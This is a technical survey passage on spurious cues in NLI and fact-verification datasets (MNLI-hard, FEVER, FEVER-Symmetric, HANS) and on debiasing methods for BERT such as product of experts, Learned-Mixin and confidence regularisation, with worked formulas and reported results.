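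MNLI's test labels are not public, so researchers must submit predictions to an online system that limits how often they can submit. This makes the original MNLI-hard inconvenient for comparing many methods or repeated runs. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore made another version from the development sets, whose labels are public. They used the same procedure, training fastText on hypotheses alone and keeping the pairs it misclassified.

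After standard fine-tuning, their BERT scored 84.4% on the matched development set and 76.6% on its hard subset. The mismatched figures were 84.5% and 77.6%. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) report 76.8% and 75.9% for BERT-base on the original hard test subsets, so the two versions of the hard subsets seem about equally difficult.

MNLI-hard is a much easier test than HANS. A model that always followed the same cues as fastText would score 0% on it by construction, but BERT is right on more than three quarters of the pairs. BERT must therefore be using the premise most of the time. It still does better on the easy pairs. If 46% of the matched development pairs are hard, the two matched scores imply that BERT was right on about 91% of the easy pairs, roughly 15 points more than on the hard ones.

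The hypothesis cue may not account for all of that difference. The pairs that a classifier gets wrong also tend to have more incorrect or debatable labels, since a mistaken label is less likely to fit the usual wording of a hypothesis. Even a model that ignored the cue would probably do somewhat worse on MNLI-hard than on the easy pairs. The advantage of MNLI-hard over HANS is that its sentences come from the same writers and genres as the rest of MNLI, so artificial templates can't explain a low score.

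### FEVER without the evidence

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of test on FEVER that Gururangan and colleagues had run on inference data. They fine-tuned BERT on claims alone and tested it on the development set, where the three labels are equally frequent. It scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. The first FEVER system had scored 52.1% with evidence, and NSMN, the leading system at the time, scored 69.7%.

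The eight-point gap between BERT and NSMN understates how much evidence helps. NSMN's 69.7% seems to be a score on the full task, in which it had to find its own evidence and would sometimes have found the wrong sentences. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, made a fairer comparison by training RoBERTa with and without supplied evidence.

| RoBERTa on FEVER | Claim only | Claim and evidence |
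|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| Supported and Refuted only | 79.1% | 92.2% |

Evidence adds 27 points when all three labels are included. Some of that gain may come from the NotEnoughInfo claims, whose substitute sentences from the closest Wikipedia page can be recognisably off topic. Without those claims, evidence adds only 13 points, and RoBERTa can label nearly four out of five claims correctly from their wording alone.

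RoBERTa's claim-only score is almost the same as BERT's. The cue is a property of FEVER's claims, and a model with better pretraining can learn it just as easily.

Thorne and Vlachos also tested two fact-checking datasets of real-world claims, Liar-Plus and MultiFC. RoBERTa did slightly better on both when it saw only the claim. They still consider FEVER's cue the more serious problem. In the other two datasets, the second text isn't really evidence for or against the claim, and the patterns in the claims reflect political viewpoints. FEVER's task does require evidence, and its patterns come from shortcuts annotators took while inventing claims.

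### World knowledge or wording?

A claim-only classifier might label a claim correctly because it has learned facts about the world. BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims, so BERT could in principle label the claim "Trevor Griffiths was born on April 4, 1935" from what it learned there.

To test this, Schuster and colleagues used InferSent, an older and simpler sentence classifier that represents each word by a vector. One version used GloVe embeddings, which reflect how words are used in a large body of text and so carry some information about the world. The other started with random vectors, so its only information came from FEVER's training claims. The classifier scored 57.3% with GloVe and 54.1% with random vectors.

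The version with random vectors was still 21 points above the 33.3% baseline, and BERT was 28 points above it. A much weaker model with no outside knowledge therefore achieves about three quarters of BERT's gain over the baseline. The remaining quarter could come from facts that BERT picked up in pretraining, or BERT may just be better at recognising patterns in wording.

InferSent could still have learned facts from the training claims, for example by seeing many claims about the same actor, but this probably didn't help it much. The names "wyatt earp", "will ferrell" and "tim rice" are among the ten phrases most strongly associated with NotEnoughInfo in the training set, and none of them appears in a development claim.

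Even an accurate memory of Wikipedia would be the wrong basis for fact verification, because the correct label depends on the evidence, which can change. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until Simona Halep won the tournament in July 2019. A model that ignores the evidence would give the claim the same label before and after her win.

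### Finding the phrases with local mutual information

Schuster and colleagues next looked for the phrases that give the label away. An obvious method is to calculate, for each phrase $w$ and label $l$, the share of the phrase's uses that occur in claims with that label:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}.$$

The problem is that rare phrases then come out on top. A phrase that occurs once in the whole training set has a share of 100% for whichever label its claim happens to have, but it is useless for predicting other claims. Local mutual information (LMI) also takes frequency into account:

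$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}.$$

Here $p(w,l)$ is the number of times the phrase occurs in claims with the label, divided by the total number of phrase occurrences in the dataset, and $p(l)$ is the overall frequency of the label. The logarithm is zero if the phrase occurs with this label as often as expected by chance, and it grows as the association gets stronger. Multiplying by $p(w,l)$ favours phrases that occur often.

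For example, 83% of the uses of "did not" in the training set are in refuted claims. Refuted claims make up about 20.5% of the training set, so the phrase makes this label about four times as likely. With natural logarithms, the LMI of 0.00148 that Schuster and colleagues report works out as

$$\text{LMI}(\text{did not}, \text{Refuted}) \approx 0.00106 \times \ln\frac{0.83}{0.205} \approx 0.00148.$$

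The factor 0.00106 means that about one in 950 phrase occurrences is a "did not" in a refuted claim. A phrase that occurred a thousandth as often as "did not", but only in refuted claims, would have a $p(l \mid w)$ of 100% but an LMI of about 0.000002, several hundred times smaller than that of "did not". By contrast, "to be" is so common that it ranks eighth on the list for refuted claims, although only half of its uses are in them.

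The table gives some of the two-word phrases with the highest LMI for each label. Each percentage is the share of a phrase's uses that occur in claims with that label. Some phrases look odd because the processing dropped short words. For example, "incapable being" presumably stands for "incapable of being".

| Phrase | Label | Training set | Development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | Refuted | 83% | 90% |
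| yet to | Refuted | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | Refuted | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | Refuted | 88% | 96% |
| incapable being | Refuted | 89% | 96% |
| least one | Supported | 90% | 77% |
| person who | Supported | 90% | 61% |
| from america | Supported | 89% | 74% |
| award winning | NotEnoughInfo | 52% | 79% |
| worked with | NotEnoughInfo | 40% | 56% |

The cues for refuted claims look stronger in the development set than in the training set, and those for supported claims look weaker, mostly because the label frequencies differ. Refuted claims rise from a fifth of the training set to a third of the development set, while supported claims fall from 55% to a third. If "did not" kept the same association with each label, balancing the labels would raise the refuted share of claims containing it from 83% to 90%, matching the development set. The same calculation for "least one" predicts a fall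 in the supported share from 90% to 79%, close to the actual 77%. Some phrases are less stable, such as "person who", whose share fell much further than the label frequencies can explain. But the strongest cues work about as well on the development set as on the training set, so we can't tell from in-distribution accuracy whether a model relies on them.

Most of the phrases for refuted claims are negations, which Schuster and colleagues attribute to the way annotators changed true claims into false ones. The redesigned interface, which discouraged the word "not", seems to have had a limited effect. "Did not" is still at the top of the list, and many of the other phrases, such as "failed to", "refused to" and "unable to", negate a claim without using the word.

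Using the thousand phrases with the highest LMI for each label, Schuster and colleagues also estimated that 34.3% of refuted claims, 32.8% of supported claims and 16.2% of NotEnoughInfo claims in the development set contain a phrase associated with their own label. Cues for NotEnoughInfo are rarer and less stable, probably because no single type of alteration produces that label as reliably as negation produces a refuted claim.

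### Building FEVER-Symmetric

Schuster and colleagues built a test set, FEVER-Symmetric, in which each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. They chose this over removing every claim with a suspicious phrase, which would leave less obvious cues in place. For each original FEVER pair they used, they wrote a second pair by hand with the same label but the opposite facts. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gave two more pairs with the other label. One of their examples, with the original evidence slightly reworded, starts from a claim about the basketball player Magic Johnson.

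| Claim | Evidence | Label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | He played for the Lakers as point guard for 13 seasons. | Refuted | Original pair |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | He played for the Giants and no other team. | Refuted | Written by hand |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | He played for the Giants and no other team. | Supported | Original claim, new evidence |
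| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | He played for the Lakers as point guard for 13 seasons. | Supported | New claim, original evidence |

"Did not" now occurs in one refuted pair and one supported pair. Every other phrase in the claims is balanced in the same way, so $p(l \mid w)$ is always 50%. A model that uses only the claim gives the same answer for both pairs containing that claim, so it can't be right more than half the time. The evidence sentences are balanced too, so a model that uses only the evidence has the same limit.

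Memorized facts don't help either, because half of the evidence is false. A model relying on facts about Johnson's career would reject the claim that he did not play for the Lakers, but it has to accept the claim when the evidence is that he played only for the Giants. General knowledge can still help in interpreting the evidence. Another original claim in the set is that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and the evidence is that he belonged to a street gang with roots in South Central Los Angeles. Recognizing that this refutes the claim requires the knowledge that Los Angeles isn't in Cuba.

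Schuster and colleagues used 99 supported and 140 refuted pairs as originals. Each original yields four pairs, so the full set has $4 \times 239 = 956$ pairs, half supported and half refuted.

To check the labels, they had two people annotate a random sample of 285 pairs, about 30% of the set. The annotators could choose any of FEVER's three labels and agreed with the official one in 94% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance, was 0.88. That is what one gets if chance agreement is 50%:

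$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.88.$$

People reported typos or small grammatical errors in 2% of cases. They therefore had little difficulty with the sentences, even though the researchers had invented many of them.

### What BERT scored

Schuster and colleagues tested three models trained on FEVER with evidence. ESIM is an older sentence-pair model, and NSMN is a more elaborate variant. The development scores cover only supported and refuted pairs, to match the labels in FEVER-Symmetric.

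| Model | FEVER development set | New pairs in FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

BERT lost 28 points, and its lead over the older models nearly disappeared. Reweighting the training claims to weaken the association between phrases and labels raised BERT's score to 61.6%.

The 58.3% score may be well above what a model would get by ignoring the evidence. The 50% limit on such a model holds only for complete sets of four pairs, and the score leaves out the original pairs. The released data files suggest that it covers the other three pairs in each set. Suppose a model ignores the evidence and gives "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" its original label, Refuted. It is wrong when the new evidence supports that claim. It gives the same answer to both pairs with the other claim, so it gets one of them right. Its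 score on the three new pairs is one out of three, or 33%.

A real claim-only model would not always give the original label. If it gave that label for 79% of the claims, as RoBERTa did on FEVER with two labels, it would score about 40% on the new pairs. By this comparison, BERT's 58.3% suggests that the evidence changes a fair number of its answers, though far fewer than it should.

### Two versions of the set

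Schuster and colleagues have released two versions of FEVER-Symmetric. Version 1 (labelled 0.1 in their files) is the one from their paper and is meant only for testing, so it has no separate data for tuning a debiasing method. Version 2 (labelled 0.2) includes new cases and has a development half of 708 pairs for tuning and a test half of 712 for reporting results. Thorne and Vlachos used the development half as extra training data. Some papers, including *Mind the Trade-off*, report results on both versions, and BERT's scores on the two differ enough that a result is hard to interpret without the version number.

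### Limits of FEVER-Symmetric

The set is small because people had to write the new claims and evidence by hand. If the score in the paper covers 717 new pairs, its standard error is nearly two points, even if the pairs are independent. Training also adds variation. When Schuster and colleagues repeated standard fine-tuning with five random seeds, BERT averaged 57.5% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got 56.5% with their own BERT. A one- or two-point gain from a debiasing method in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

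FEVER-Symmetric also leaves out the NotEnoughInfo label. Schuster and colleagues considered NotEnoughInfo cases easy to generate and concentrated on the other two labels. But a quarter of FEVER's training claims have this label, and a debiasing method could make a model worse at recognising missing evidence without changing its FEVER-Symmetric score.

Schuster and colleagues drew the originals at random from the pairs that NSMN had labelled correctly, so the originals are not a representative sample of FEVER either. They wanted to measure how much worse models do on the new pairs, and including originals that NSMN already got wrong would have mixed in other difficulties. The choice probably favours claims with helpful cues, because a model that relies on cues gets those claims right. It may also explain why more of the originals are refuted than supported, although the development set has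 equal numbers of both.

Anyone who trains or tunes on part of the set needs to keep each group of four together. Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, used 316 of the claims, without evidence, to check that their method scored no better than chance. They write that no index of which pairs belong together has been released, so they matched claims with opposite labels by shared words. Between 168 and 292 of the claims had a partner, depending on how much overlap they required. The identifiers in the data files may be a better way to group the pairs, because Schuster and colleagues' documentation describes each new pair's identifier as the original FEVER number with a suffix.

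Splitting a group between training and test data can push a classifier's score below chance. Konior and colleagues trained a simple classifier on BERT's representations of some claims and tested it on the others. It scored 0.425, where chance is 0.5. Two claims such as "founded in 1971" and "founded in 1991" have similar representations but opposite labels, so when one was in the training data, the classifier tended to give its label to the other. On the 88 claims for which they had found no partner, the classifier scored 0.60, which no claim-only model could get on complete groups of four.

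Finally, the set balances the wording of claims and evidence separately, but not the overlap between them. In another group, the claims are that Tim Roth is an English actor and that he is an American actor, and one piece of evidence describes him as English and the other as American. A model could label all four pairs correctly by checking whether the same nationality appears in both texts, which is the same kind of shortcut that HANS tests for in MNLI. Matching words wouldn't work for the Magic Johnson group, where the claim that he did not play for the Lakers shares more words with the evidence that refutes it.

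## Debiasing when the shortcut is known

Once researchers know that "did not" predicts Refuted in FEVER, or that complete word overlap predicts entailment in MNLI, they can estimate how well the shortcut alone would predict each training example's label. Several debiasing methods use this estimate to change the training loss. The main model, the BERT classifier the researchers want to improve, then learns less from examples the shortcut predicts correctly and relatively more from minority examples. The main model's architecture stays the same, and it runs on its own at test time.

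### Reweighting the training examples

Besides building FEVER-Symmetric, Schuster and colleagues proposed a way to train on FEVER with less reliance on claim phrases. Writing a balanced training set by hand would have cost too much, so they changed how much each existing example counts. They give example $i$ an extra weight $\alpha_i$, which is never negative, and multiply its loss by $1+\alpha_i$. For each phrase $w_j$ and label $c$, the weighted share of the phrase's claims that have the label is

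$$b_j^c = \frac{\sum_{i:\, w_j \in x_i,\; y_i = c} (1+\alpha_i)}{\sum_{i:\, w_j \in x_i} (1+\alpha_i)}.$$

They choose the weights before training by solving

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big(\sum_j \max_c b_j^c + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\Big).$$

The first term adds up the largest label share for each phrase. With three labels, this share is at least a third, and it equals a third only when the phrase gives no information about the label. The second term keeps the weights from growing too large.

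The weights lowered the refuted share of claims containing "did not" from 83% to 35%. Suppose 100 claims contain the phrase, 83 of them refuted, and each refuted claim keeps a weight of 1. To reach 35%, the other 17 need a total weight of about 154, or roughly nine each. The actual weights also depend on the other phrases in each claim.

BERT's accuracy on the new pairs in FEVER-Symmetric rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, while its accuracy on FEVER's supported and refuted development pairs fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. The older model ESIM gained about as much on the new pairs but lost nearly five points on the development set. BERT's gain is surprisingly small, given that the weights had almost removed the correlation for the strongest phrases. Either BERT also uses cues that single phrases don't capture, or the new pairs are difficult for other reasons.

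Phrase counts are of little use against word overlap, which isn't a property of any particular phrase. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a more general form of reweighting as a baseline. They first trained a bias-only model, a classifier whose input contains only the shortcut. If that model gives the correct label of example $i$ a probability of $b_{i,y_i}$, the example gets a weight of $1-b_{i,y_i}$, so the weight is 0.1 when the probability is 90% and 0.95 when it is 5%. With a bias-only model for word overlap, this reweighting raised BERT's score on HANS from 62.4% to 69.2% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI's matched development set from 84.2% to 83.5%.

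Reweighting needs examples on which the shortcut fails. If a phrase occurred only in refuted claims, it would still predict that label perfectly however the claims were weighted. Clark and colleagues also found a less obvious weakness by adding to MNLI's hypotheses an artificial token that almost always named a wrong label. This left two likely labels, so the bias-only model gave the correct one a probability of about 50% on nearly every example. The weights were therefore almost all the same, and reweighting recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that an older, non-BERT classifier had lost because of the token.

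### Product of experts

Product of experts avoids this problem by using the bias-only model's probabilities for all the labels. This older technique for combining models multiplies their output probabilities and rescales the result to sum to one. On the artificial token, it recovered most of the lost accuracy. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) proposed it for debiasing at about the same time as Clark and colleagues and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did.

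The designer decides what the bias-only model receives. For MNLI-hard, it receives only the hypothesis, and for FEVER-Symmetric, only the claim. For HANS, Clark and colleagues use a few overlap features, such as whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words, and how similar the two sentences' word vectors are. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues add a feature for whether the hypothesis is a constituent of the premise. These features closely match the three heuristics behind HANS, so the designer uses knowledge of the test, though not its examples.

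During training, the main model's probabilities $p$ and the bias-only model's probabilities $b$ combine into

$$\hat{p} = \operatorname{softmax}(\log p + \log b),$$

and the loss is the cross-entropy of $\hat{p}$. Suppose the main model's output for entailment, neutral and contradiction is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the bias-only model's output is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) because the two sentences share all their words. The products are 0.36, 0.015 and 0.015, which rescale to about (0.92, 0.04, 0.04). If the label is entailment, the loss is $-\ln 0.92 \approx 0.08$, compared with 0.92 for the main model alone. If the label is contradiction, the loss is 3.26 instead of 1.20.

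The main model learns from the gradient of this loss, which for the correct label's score is that label's combined probability minus one. When the shortcut is right, the gradient is $0.92 - 1 = -0.08$, compared with $0.4 - 1 = -0.6$ in standard fine-tuning, so the example pushes the main model towards entailment about an eighth as strongly. When the label is contradiction, the push towards that label grows from 0.7 to 0.96, and the push away from entailment grows from 0.4 to 0.92.

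These pushes balance when the main model's predictions don't depend on the cue. Suppose the cue points to the right label 90% of the time, each of the other two labels is right 5% of the time, and nothing else in the examples helps. Standard fine-tuning would train the main model to give the cue's label a probability of 90%. In product of experts, the bias-only model already supplies that 90%, so the main model minimises the loss by giving each label a probability of one third. It can lower the loss further only by learning something the bias-only model has not learned. He and colleagues describe this as fitting the residual of the bias-only model.

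Clark and colleagues also give a probabilistic justification. Let $x^b$ be the shortcut features and $x^{-b}$ everything else in the example. If the two are independent once the label $c$ is known, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c \mid x^{b})}{p(c)}.$$

The bias-only model estimates $p(c \mid x^b)$, so training the product to predict the label should leave the main model to estimate $p(c \mid x^{-b})$. Clark and colleagues drop the label prior $p(c)$ because MNLI's labels are equally frequent. FEVER's training labels are not, so a claim-only model can also learn that Supported is more common. Product of experts then discourages the main model from learning the same imbalance. This could improve results on FEVER's balanced development set and on FEVER-Symmetric even if the main model used the evidence no more than before.

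Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report the largest gain on FEVER-Symmetric, where product of experts raised BERT's accuracy by 9.8 points, from 56.5% to 66.3%. Accuracy on FEVER's development set also rose, from 86.0% to 86.5%. On HANS, the score rose by 4.4 points in their experiments and 5.5 in Clark and colleagues'. The gains on MNLI-hard were smaller, at 1.5 points on the matched development pairs and 1.7 on the mismatched, again with no loss on the full development sets. BERT was already right on more than three quarters of the MNLI-hard pairs, so it had less room to improve there.

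### Learned-Mixin

The independence assumption can fail when other features of an example indicate whether the shortcut is reliable. Clark and colleagues built such a case by adding two tokens to each MNLI hypothesis. In 80% of examples, the first token matched the correct label 90% of the time and the last token was "0". In the other 20%, the first token was random and the last was "1". The bias-only model received only the first token, but the main model received both.

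When the last token was "1", the bias-only model's output was useless, so the main model learned to cancel it out by lowering its own probability for the label the first token named. That probability averaged 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given 33%. This left the main model biased against the cue at test time, when the bias-only model was removed.

Clark and colleagues' solution, Learned-Mixin, adds a gate $g(x)$ that sets how strongly the bias-only model counts for each example:

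$$\hat{p} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\big(1+e^{w \cdot h}\big).$$

Here $h$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $w$ is a vector that it learns with its other parameters. The formula keeps the gate positive, so the main model can't reverse the shortcut. The method is equivalent to product of experts when the gate is 1 and standard fine-tuning when it is 0. With a gate of 0.5, the probabilities in the earlier example combine to about (0.74, 0.13, 0.13), with a loss of 0.30 if the shortcut is right and 2.04 if it is wrong. In the two-token experiment, the gate fell almost to zero when the first token was random. Accuracy reached 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for product of experts and 63.2% without debiasing.

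The gate also gives the main model a way around the method, because it can learn the shortcut itself and set the gate to zero. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add an entropy penalty to the loss,

$$R = \omega\, H\big(\operatorname{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\omega$ sets the penalty's strength. At a gate of zero, the distribution inside $H$ is uniform and its entropy is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. At a gate of 1, it is the bias-only output (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), with an entropy of 0.39. The penalty therefore favours a larger gate whenever the bias-only model prefers one label.

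On HANS, Learned-Mixin raised BERT's score from 62.4% to only 64.0%. With the entropy penalty, the score reached 66.2%, still lower than with plain product of experts. Learned-Mixin left MNLI accuracy almost unchanged. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test set, because HANS has no separate development set, so the 66.2% may be slightly too high. They did not test on FEVER, but Utama and colleagues did in *Mind the Trade-off*. With the default penalty, Learned-Mixin raised BERT's accuracy from 57.9% to 60.4% on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric and lowered it from 85.8% to 83.1% on FEVER's development set.

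The method did much better on a visual question-answering test. It gained nearly ten points there before Clark and colleagues added the penalty, while product of experts gained less than one. The gate may therefore be more useful for some shortcuts than for word overlap.

### Debiased focal loss

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also proposed a simpler loss. Debiased focal loss multiplies the main model's ordinary loss by a factor that depends on the bias-only model's probability for the correct label:

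$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-b_{i,y_i}\big)^{\gamma}\log p_{i,y_i}.$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives standard fine-tuning, and $\gamma = 1$ gives Clark and colleagues' reweighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use $\gamma = 2$. In the earlier example, if the label is entailment, the factor is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and the loss falls from 0.92 to about 0.01. If the label is contradiction, the factor is $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$ and the loss falls from 1.20 to 1.09. Unlike product of experts, this method never raises the loss on a minority example. It increases the relative weight of such examples only by reducing the loss on other examples by a larger factor.

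Debiased focal loss raised BERT's HANS score by 7.4 points, from 61.9% to 69.3%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues list this gain in their introduction alongside a 9.8-point gain on FEVER-Symmetric, but the FEVER-Symmetric gain came from a different method. Debiased focal loss gained 7.5 points on FEVER-Symmetric and lost almost three on the development set. It gained 0.8 points on the matched half of MNLI-hard. With $\gamma = 3$, the HANS score reached 72.0%, but they had chosen that value of $\gamma$ by its HANS score.

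The HANS scores differ more when broken down by label. The table shows BERT's accuracy averaged over the three heuristics. The first five rows come from Clark and colleagues and the last three from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues.

| Training method | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | HANS overall | MNLI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 98.4% | 26.4% | 62.4% | 84.2% |
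| Reweighting | 77.7% | 60.6% | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Product of experts | 64.7% | 71.2% | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Learned-Mixin | 98.1% | 29.9% | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 96.1% | 36.2% | 66.2% | 84.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 98.4% | 25.4% | 61.9% | 84.5% |
| Product of experts | 96.0% | 36.6% | 66.3% | 84.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | 90.0% | 48.5% | 69.3% | 84.0% |

The two versions of product of experts reach similar overall scores with very different gains and losses. Clark and colleagues' model gained 45 points on non-entailed pairs and lost 34 on entailed ones, whereas Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' model gained 11 and lost only about two. Both use the same formula, so the difference probably comes from the bias-only models. Clark and colleagues gave entailment and non-entailment equal total weight when training their bias-only model, and they finished training it before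 training the main model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used slightly different features and trained the bias-only and main models together.

Plain reweighting does at least as well on HANS as the more elaborate methods. Clark and colleagues noticed that scores varied a lot between runs and suggested that combining two models may have made BERT even less stable.

### The cost in in-distribution accuracy

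Most of these methods lose some accuracy on the original development set, partly because the shortcut still works there. The main model also learns little from examples that can be solved with the shortcut, even though they may contain other useful information. Clark and colleagues compare this to having less training data. They write that, ideally, the main model would have to solve those examples by other means.

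He and colleagues tested an extreme version by deleting every training example that the bias-only model labelled correctly. BERT's accuracy on MNLI's development set fell from 84.5% to 65.5% when the bias-only model was hypothesis-only, and to 51.7% when it used hand-picked word-overlap and negation features. Product of experts with the same two bias-only models kept accuracy at 84.3% and 81.7%, so reducing an example's influence hurts accuracy far less than removing it. Deletion also leaves a training set on which the shortcut is usually wrong, so the main model can learn the reverse of the shortcut.

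Utama and colleagues found that when BERT was trained with product of experts to rely less on word overlap, it lost accuracy mostly on examples that the bias-only model could solve. When they put the bias-only model back at test time, BERT regained its original accuracy on MNLI, but its HANS score also returned to roughly its starting level.

### Confidence regularisation

In confidence regularisation, Utama and colleagues try to avoid the loss by keeping every example in training and lowering only the confidence that the main model should have in its answer. They first fine-tune an ordinary BERT, called the teacher, and record its output probabilities $t_i$ for each training example. A bias-only model then supplies $\beta_i$, its probability for the correct label. They soften the teacher's output with

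$$s_i = \operatorname{softmax}\big((1-\beta_i)\log t_i\big).$$

Utama and colleagues raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power $1-\beta_i$ and rescale them to sum to one. They then train a new BERT to reproduce the rescaled probabilities $s_{i,j}$, using the loss $-\sum_j s_{i,j} \log p_{i,j}$, where $p_{i,j}$ are the new model's probabilities.

If the teacher outputs (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) for an entailed pair with high word overlap and $\beta = 0.9$, raising each probability to the power 0.1 gives about 0.995, 0.704 and 0.676, which rescale to (0.42, 0.30, 0.28). If $\beta$ were 0.1, the target would be (0.93, 0.04, 0.03), almost the same as the teacher's output. Entailment is still the most probable label in both cases. With $\beta = 0.9$, the main model therefore keeps learning the right answer from pairs the shortcut solves, but it learns to treat overlap as only weak evidence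 for entailment, which other information in the sentences can more easily outweigh.

The method depends on the teacher classifying the minority examples correctly. If the teacher followed the shortcut and predicted entailment for a contradiction with 95% confidence, $\beta$ would be low, because the bias-only model would give the correct label little probability. The formula would then keep the teacher's wrong prediction nearly unchanged as the target. The problem may be limited in practice, since the teacher has trained on the correct labels of those examples.

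Utama and colleagues compared the method with three others, using BERT-base. The scores are averages over five runs, except for the MNLI-hard scores, which come from one model per method. For MNLI, they trained one model against word overlap and tested it on HANS, and trained a second against hypothesis cues and tested it on MNLI-hard. The MNLI development scores in the table come from the second model.

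| Test set | Standard fine-tuning | Schuster's reweighting | Product of experts | Learned-Mixin | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.1% | – | 69.2% | 64.9% | 69.1% |
| MNLI development, matched | 84.3% | – | 83.5% | 80.5% | 84.6% |
| MNLI-hard, matched | 76.8% | – | 79.8% | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| MNLI-hard, mismatched | 75.9% | – | 78.7% | 78.2% | 77.3% |
| FEVER development | 85.8% | 85.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 86.4% |
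| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 57.9% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 65.5% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Confidence regularisation kept BERT's in-distribution accuracy on both datasets. The model trained against word overlap kept its MNLI development accuracy of 84.3%, whereas product of experts reached the same HANS score but lost 1.6 points on the matched test set. Utama and colleagues describe the HANS gain as 7 points, although their averages differ by 8.

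The method gained only about half as much as product of experts on MNLI-hard. On both versions of FEVER-Symmetric, the older phrase reweighting did slightly better and lost only 0.3 points on the FEVER development set. These gaps on FEVER-Symmetric are small compared with the variation between runs, but the results give little reason to prefer the more complicated methods on that dataset. Product of experts gained 3.8 points on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric, far less than the 9.8 that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported.

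Part of the gain on HANS did not depend on modeling the shortcut. When Utama and colleagues trained a new BERT on the teacher's unsoftened output, without a bias-only model, its HANS score rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. When they instead weighted each example by the softened probability of its correct label, and did not use the teacher's output as the target, the score was 65.3%. The full method, which combines both parts, reached 69.1%.

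Confidence regularisation works less well when the shortcut predicts the correct label on too many training examples. The overlap model gave the correct label more than 80% probability on only 12% of MNLI examples, but on 53% of examples in QQP, the dataset of duplicate questions. Most targets for QQP were therefore close to uniform, and the main model could learn little from them. The main model's accuracy on QQP's duplicate pairs fell from 88.4% to 85.0%, and its accuracy on the non-duplicate pairs in PAWS rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%. Product of experts reached 49.9% on PAWS's non-duplicate pairs, but its accuracy on the duplicate pairs dropped from 96.9% to 71.0%.

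### When the designer models the wrong shortcut

All of these methods assume that the designer knows which shortcut to remove. MNLI allows a direct test of this assumption because it has two well-documented shortcuts, each with its own challenge set. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT against one shortcut and tested it on both challenge sets, then trained it against both shortcuts at once. To do this with product of experts, they multiplied the main model's output by the outputs of both bias-only models.

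| Bias-only model in product of experts | MNLI-hard, mismatched | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 61.9% |
| Hypothesis only | 79.2% | 60.4% |
| Word overlap | 77.9% | 66.3% |
| Both | 78.6% | 68.0% |

Training against hypothesis cues did not improve the HANS score, which fell by 1.5 points, within its normal variation. Training against overlap raised the MNLI-hard score by only 0.4 points. Joint training improved both scores, so a designer who knows both shortcuts can train against both at once. But the table suggests that training against one shortcut does little to reduce a model's reliance on another that the designer has missed.

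He et al. got a different result when they trained BERT with three bias-only models. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on the non-entailed pairs in HANS and averaged it over the three heuristics. F1 was 7 after standard fine-tuning and 58 with the bias-only model that used hand-picked overlap and negation features. A hypothesis-only model has no access to the overlap between premise and hypothesis, so one would expect it to help much less, but F1 with it was still 48. An older classifier that ignores word order came much closer to that expectation, with an F1 of 0 after standard fine-tuning, 40 with the hand-picked features and 5 with the hypothesis-only model.

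It's unclear why the wrong bias-only model helped BERT so much in this experiment and not in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues'. Training length may have contributed, because He and colleagues trained their debiased BERT for eight epochs and the standard one for four. HANS scores also vary a lot from run to run. Reducing the influence of easy examples may also shift training towards harder ones in general, including some that contradict the overlap heuristic. Together with the gain Utama and colleagues got from a teacher alone, this result means a higher HANS score doesn't prove that the bias-only model captured word overlap.

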